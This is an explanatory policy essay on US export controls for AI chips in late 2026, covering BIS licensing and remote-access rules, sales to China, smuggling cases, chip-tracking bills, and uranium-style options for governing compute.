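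Sellers need permission to export a chip from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. No rule covers transfers inside the United States. BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote to control goods and technology going to foreigners, not to decide which Americans may buy a product. Even the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for chips going to nearly every country, did not restrict domestic sales. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

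The Atomic Energy Commission's licensing covered almost any transfer of uranium within the United States, but American law did not apply to ore in the Congo.

### Chips that never enter the United States

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can go to a customer elsewhere in Asia without ever crossing the American border. BIS controls such chips through its foreign direct product rules:

1. TSMC makes the chip with American software and machinery.
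2. If the chip is powerful enough and is going to a restricted country or company, the rules treat it like an American export.
3. The seller needs a BIS licence to send it from Taiwan to Shenzhen.
4. If the seller ships it without one, the United States can impose penalties and cut the company off from American technology.

BIS expanded these rules in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). They work because TSMC depends on American machinery and customers, so it has a strong reason to comply even though the US government has no police powers in Taiwan.

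A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know who will use them. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design firm after a chip like one it had made for the firm turned up in a Huawei processor. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to help foundries and packaging companies comply with the controls. Under this rule, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled unless the foundry can show otherwise.

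The November rule leaves foundries fewer ways to do that, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Foundries also need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so the rule immediately disrupts the business of any that BIS has not already approved.

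A chipmaker that can do without American technology has much less reason to obey American rules. To stop Chinese companies from reaching that point, the United States wants to keep advanced chipmaking machinery out of China. Two of the most important suppliers are ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so American officials need help from the Dutch and Japanese governments.

### Sales to China in December 2026

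In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. A month later, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), BIS began to consider applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The January rule also gave American buyers a kind of priority by allowing a company to sell China at most half as much total computing power of a given product as it sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

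BIS then approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the chips had shipped by 11 May and that Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. So in December 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully buy an H200 from a licensed supplier, but Nvidia was not delivering any.

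### China's orders to its own companies

American policy may not be the only reason the chips did not ship, because the Chinese government had been telling companies not to buy them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September, according to the Financial Times, the agency told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

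Reuters reported two further steps. In November 2025, Chinese officials told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete. In January 2026, soon after the American government agreed to H200 sales, Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. The Chinese government approved some imports later that month, so it was rationing foreign chips rather than banning them outright.

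Congress had reduced demand for uranium indirectly, by reserving its later uses to the government. Chinese officials controlled demand for chips directly, leaving companies free to train AI systems but telling them which chips not to buy. This was fairly easy because a few large companies buy most of the chips and all of them need the government's goodwill.

It is hard to say how many purchases the orders prevented. The orders may explain why the H200s went unshipped, but American licence conditions could also have held up the sales. Demand for Nvidia's chips did not disappear. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The orders may therefore have led some companies to rent chips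 abroad instead of buying them at home.

The orders also weaken a common objection to American export controls, which The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* presents as the strongest. The objection is that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. But the Chinese government was already protecting that market when it told companies to turn down chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell. The objection still has some merit for the most advanced chips, since nobody knows whether the government would have let companies buy Blackwells.

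### Renting a chip without receiving it

Anyone who wanted to use uranium had to obtain it, so the Commission could control its use by controlling who received it. But a company can use an AI chip on another continent by renting time on it. BIS previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

The November rule changes this. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing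 performance, a measure BIS already used to rate chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s.

Suppose a data centre in Thailand has 2,000 H200s and rents them to local banks. The banks leave, and three Chinese companies rent 300 chips each. The chips don't move or change owner, but Chinese companies now use 900 of them, which is over the limit. BIS counts the change as a transfer within Thailand, so the data centre needs a licence even if somebody else imported the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can become subject to the rule in this way.

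The data centre cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several buildings if they share computing resources. If it refuses to name its customers, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows a licence is necessary. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social networks.

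BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The bill has not become law. A data centre operator that challenged the rule in court could cite both the bill and BIS's earlier advice.

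The rule also does not cover chips that stay in the United States. If the three Chinese companies rented their 900 chips in Texas, it would not apply, because nobody would have exported a chip.

### The chip bills in Congress

Several bills would turn parts of export policy into law or add to it. Most of their supporters hope to pass them as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, record. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists three chip bills in the Senate version. This was the position in the first days of December:

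| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported chips are | A House committee passed it in March 2026, and it is in the Senate's defence bill. Not law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block export licences. A revised text, as Lau and colleagues describe it, would also stop China for good from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely | In the Senate's defence bill, with the wording under negotiation. Not law |
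| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking machinery for China | In the Senate's defence bill. Not law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority over rented computing power | Not law |
| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers ahead of buyers in restricted countries | Congress dropped it from the previous year's defence bill |

House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the final bill, and Trump would find it hard to veto a bill that funds the armed forces. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Any measure that has not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

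### How a location check works

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached a prohibited user (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The Commerce Department could choose between inspecting data centres, accepting statements from companies, and requiring chips to transmit their location.

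Brass and Aarne (2024) describe the last method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler could delay the reply, making the chip seem farther away, but could not speed it up. His best chance would be to copy the secret key that identifies the chip and answer from a machine near the server.

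The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's engineers and other representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed. The account fits fairly well with Nvidia's later announcement, in November, that it would require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips were.

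The bill could still become a weak law. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, notes that the committee's text would allow "periodic" inspections. An owner who knew when the inspectors were coming could move chips into or out of the building first. The text would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the first requirements. A location check can only show that a chip is in the wrong place, and nothing in the bill would switch the chip off.

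### Smuggling when buyers will pay more

A smuggler weighs the higher price in a closed market against the risk of losing the goods. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 in Singapore and sells for $45,000 in China. Ignoring fines and prison, he breaks even if officials seize one chip in three, because the other two bring in $90,000, the cost of all three. If the Chinese price is $60,000, he breaks even if they seize half. The Commission had little need to worry about smuggling within the United States, because no private buyer offered more for uranium than it did.

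Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the smuggling. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia maintains that the known diversion is tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has.

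Even the middle estimate is less than a sixth of the number of chips that BIS had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026. The figures cover different years and different chips, but they suggest that licensing decisions can matter more than smuggling, because a government that grants licences freely may let buyers have far more chips than smugglers could supply.

The prosecutions are becoming larger. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with sending about 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, partly using a company that claimed to deal in property. The next month the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*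 (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. That sum equals about two days of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

Investigators can also be slow. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a large Nvidia customer. In June 2025, Nvidia's general counsel put it on a list of companies not to supply after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026. The Justice Department is still investigating. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips.

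Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that chips had reached China through "our customers’ customers’ customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before anyone uses it, and BIS has to rely on each of them to check the next. By contrast, there were at most a few dozen uranium mills, and they nearly always delivered their concentrate straight to the Commission.

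### A chip version of the uranium rules

Export law can do little about an American company that trains a dangerous AI system in Texas. To control that, Congress would need something closer to the Atomic Energy Act:

| Rule for uranium | Counterpart for chips | Nearest rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to transfer or receive source material | Registry of chips, with a licence for transfers | Export licences |
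| Licence to use atomic energy | Licence to run a large data centre or train a large AI system | The remote-access rule, for foreign data centres |
| Government title to fissionable material | Government title to chips, which companies would lease | None |

#### A registry and a transfer licence

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a registry in which the maker would record each advanced chip's identity, and buyers and sellers would report every later sale. The government would learn from the registry who had the chips, but to deny them to anyone, it would also need Congress to forbid transfers without a licence, as Congress did for uranium in 1946.

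*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) shows how inspectors could use such records. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the AI system they were training. The owner would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check that the copies matched it. A government would also monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could train a system on chips that inspectors did not know about.

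Congress would have to pass a new law, because export law does not cover domestic sales. The usual objection is that licensing would burden universities, small firms and people who buy graphics cards for games. Congress could exempt them, much as the Commission's first rules exempted anyone with less than ten pounds of source material in ore from registering. A company might then divide its chips among subsidiaries so that each stayed under the limit. The law could address this by adding up the computing power of linked data centres, as the remote-access rule does, but officials would have to find the links. Registration would probably cost little compared with the price of the chips. Delays in approving transfers could cost much more, especially for a small cloud company that had borrowed to buy chips and could not rent them out while it waited.

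#### A licence to use chips

Foster plans to propose a licence for operating advanced chips in 2027, according to Infobae. Each chip would have to verify that it had a valid licence before it could connect. The government could then stop a smuggled chip from working by refusing to renew its licence, which a location check cannot do. The government could also stop domestic owners who had bought their chips lawfully from using them. Remote use would no longer be a loophole, because the licence would cover running the chip.

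A government with this power could favour its friends or shut down a critic's business. The history of the export licences makes this worry reasonable, because Trump allowed the H200 sales in return for a share of the money and later pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive. Congress could reduce the danger by publishing the conditions for a licence and requiring officials to grant one to anyone who met them, much as it did in 1946 for licences to use atomic energy. Courts could then overturn an arbitrary refusal. But they might act too slowly to save a company whose chips had stopped working, so the law would also need to keep existing licences valid during an appeal.

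Another approach is to license the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body issue such licences. Whether a company needs one could depend on how much computation it uses in a training run. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report runs of more than 10^26 operations.

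An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days, and 30,000 chips a little over three months. The 750 chips in the remote-access rule would need more than ten years. BIS has therefore set its limit for Chinese customers far below the level at which Biden asked American companies even to file a report.

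Critics fear that licensing would slow innovation and protect the largest companies from new rivals. A high threshold would reduce much of this risk, because few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss a larger number of dangerous systems. Each time officials lowered it, more small developers would need licenses. Officials would also have to decide how to count training that a company splits into several runs.

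#### Government title

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that a single international institution develop advanced AI and that its member countries forbid everyone else to do so. This resembles the Commission's exclusive ownership of plants that produce fissionable material. The proposal does not require public ownership of every chip, but a government could enforce it by keeping title to powerful chips and leasing them for permitted uses. It could then take a chip back when the lease ended, without having to requisition it.

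Congress would have to authorise the government to buy AI chips and make private ownership of them illegal. Buying Nvidia's current data-centre output would cost about $430 billion a year. The government could recover much of this by renting the chips to companies, but it would bear the loss if they stopped renting. It would also owe compensation if it took title to chips that companies already owned.

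The main objection is that one institution would hold enormous power and face no competition. Supporters reply that an international body would answer to many governments, and that a race between private companies is more dangerous. The reply is weaker for a national body, whose officials would both decide what counts as safe and control the only advanced systems. Congress took eighteen years to relax the government's monopoly on reactor fuel.

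### Ageing chips and an existing market

Uranium oxide that the Commission bought in 1948 was just as useful in 1970, but chips eventually fail, and most become expensive to run compared with newer ones long before that. Nvidia has recently introduced a new generation about every two years. If each generation were twice as powerful as the last, a company that could buy no new chips for six years would end up with an eighth of the computing power of a rival that had the same number of chips and replaced them with each new generation.

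Ageing makes denial easier, because a government that controls new sales does not have to recover every chip it has let go, and smugglers have to keep bringing in new ones. But better training methods let companies do more with old chips, which reduces this advantage. Ageing is a disadvantage for a government that wants an assured supply, because it could not stockpile chips for a decade, as it could uranium.

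Barring private companies from using AI chips would also destroy a very large market. The ban on uranium glazes hurt some potters, and the government's monopoly of reactor fuel cost companies little while there were no reactors to run. The largest cloud companies, however, would lose much of the value of the data centres they are building now. Nvidia alone lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned, which suggests how investors might react to a law that removed most of its customers. The companies would fight such a law in Congress, as Standard Chemical fought restrictions on radium.

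If the law passed anyway, chips would at first be very cheap and the government could buy as many as it liked, but later it would have trouble getting better ones. Private customers now pay for new designs and factories, and the government would have to pay for these instead, as the Commission paid for mines and mills. Keeping even a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre business going at today's prices would cost about $108 billion a year.

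Congress could avoid most of this damage by requiring permission only for the most dangerous use, training very large new AI systems. Companies could still buy chips to run existing systems. But the same chips can usually do both jobs, so an inspector would need records of the computation to tell which one a company was using them for. With uranium, an inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the share of uranium-235.
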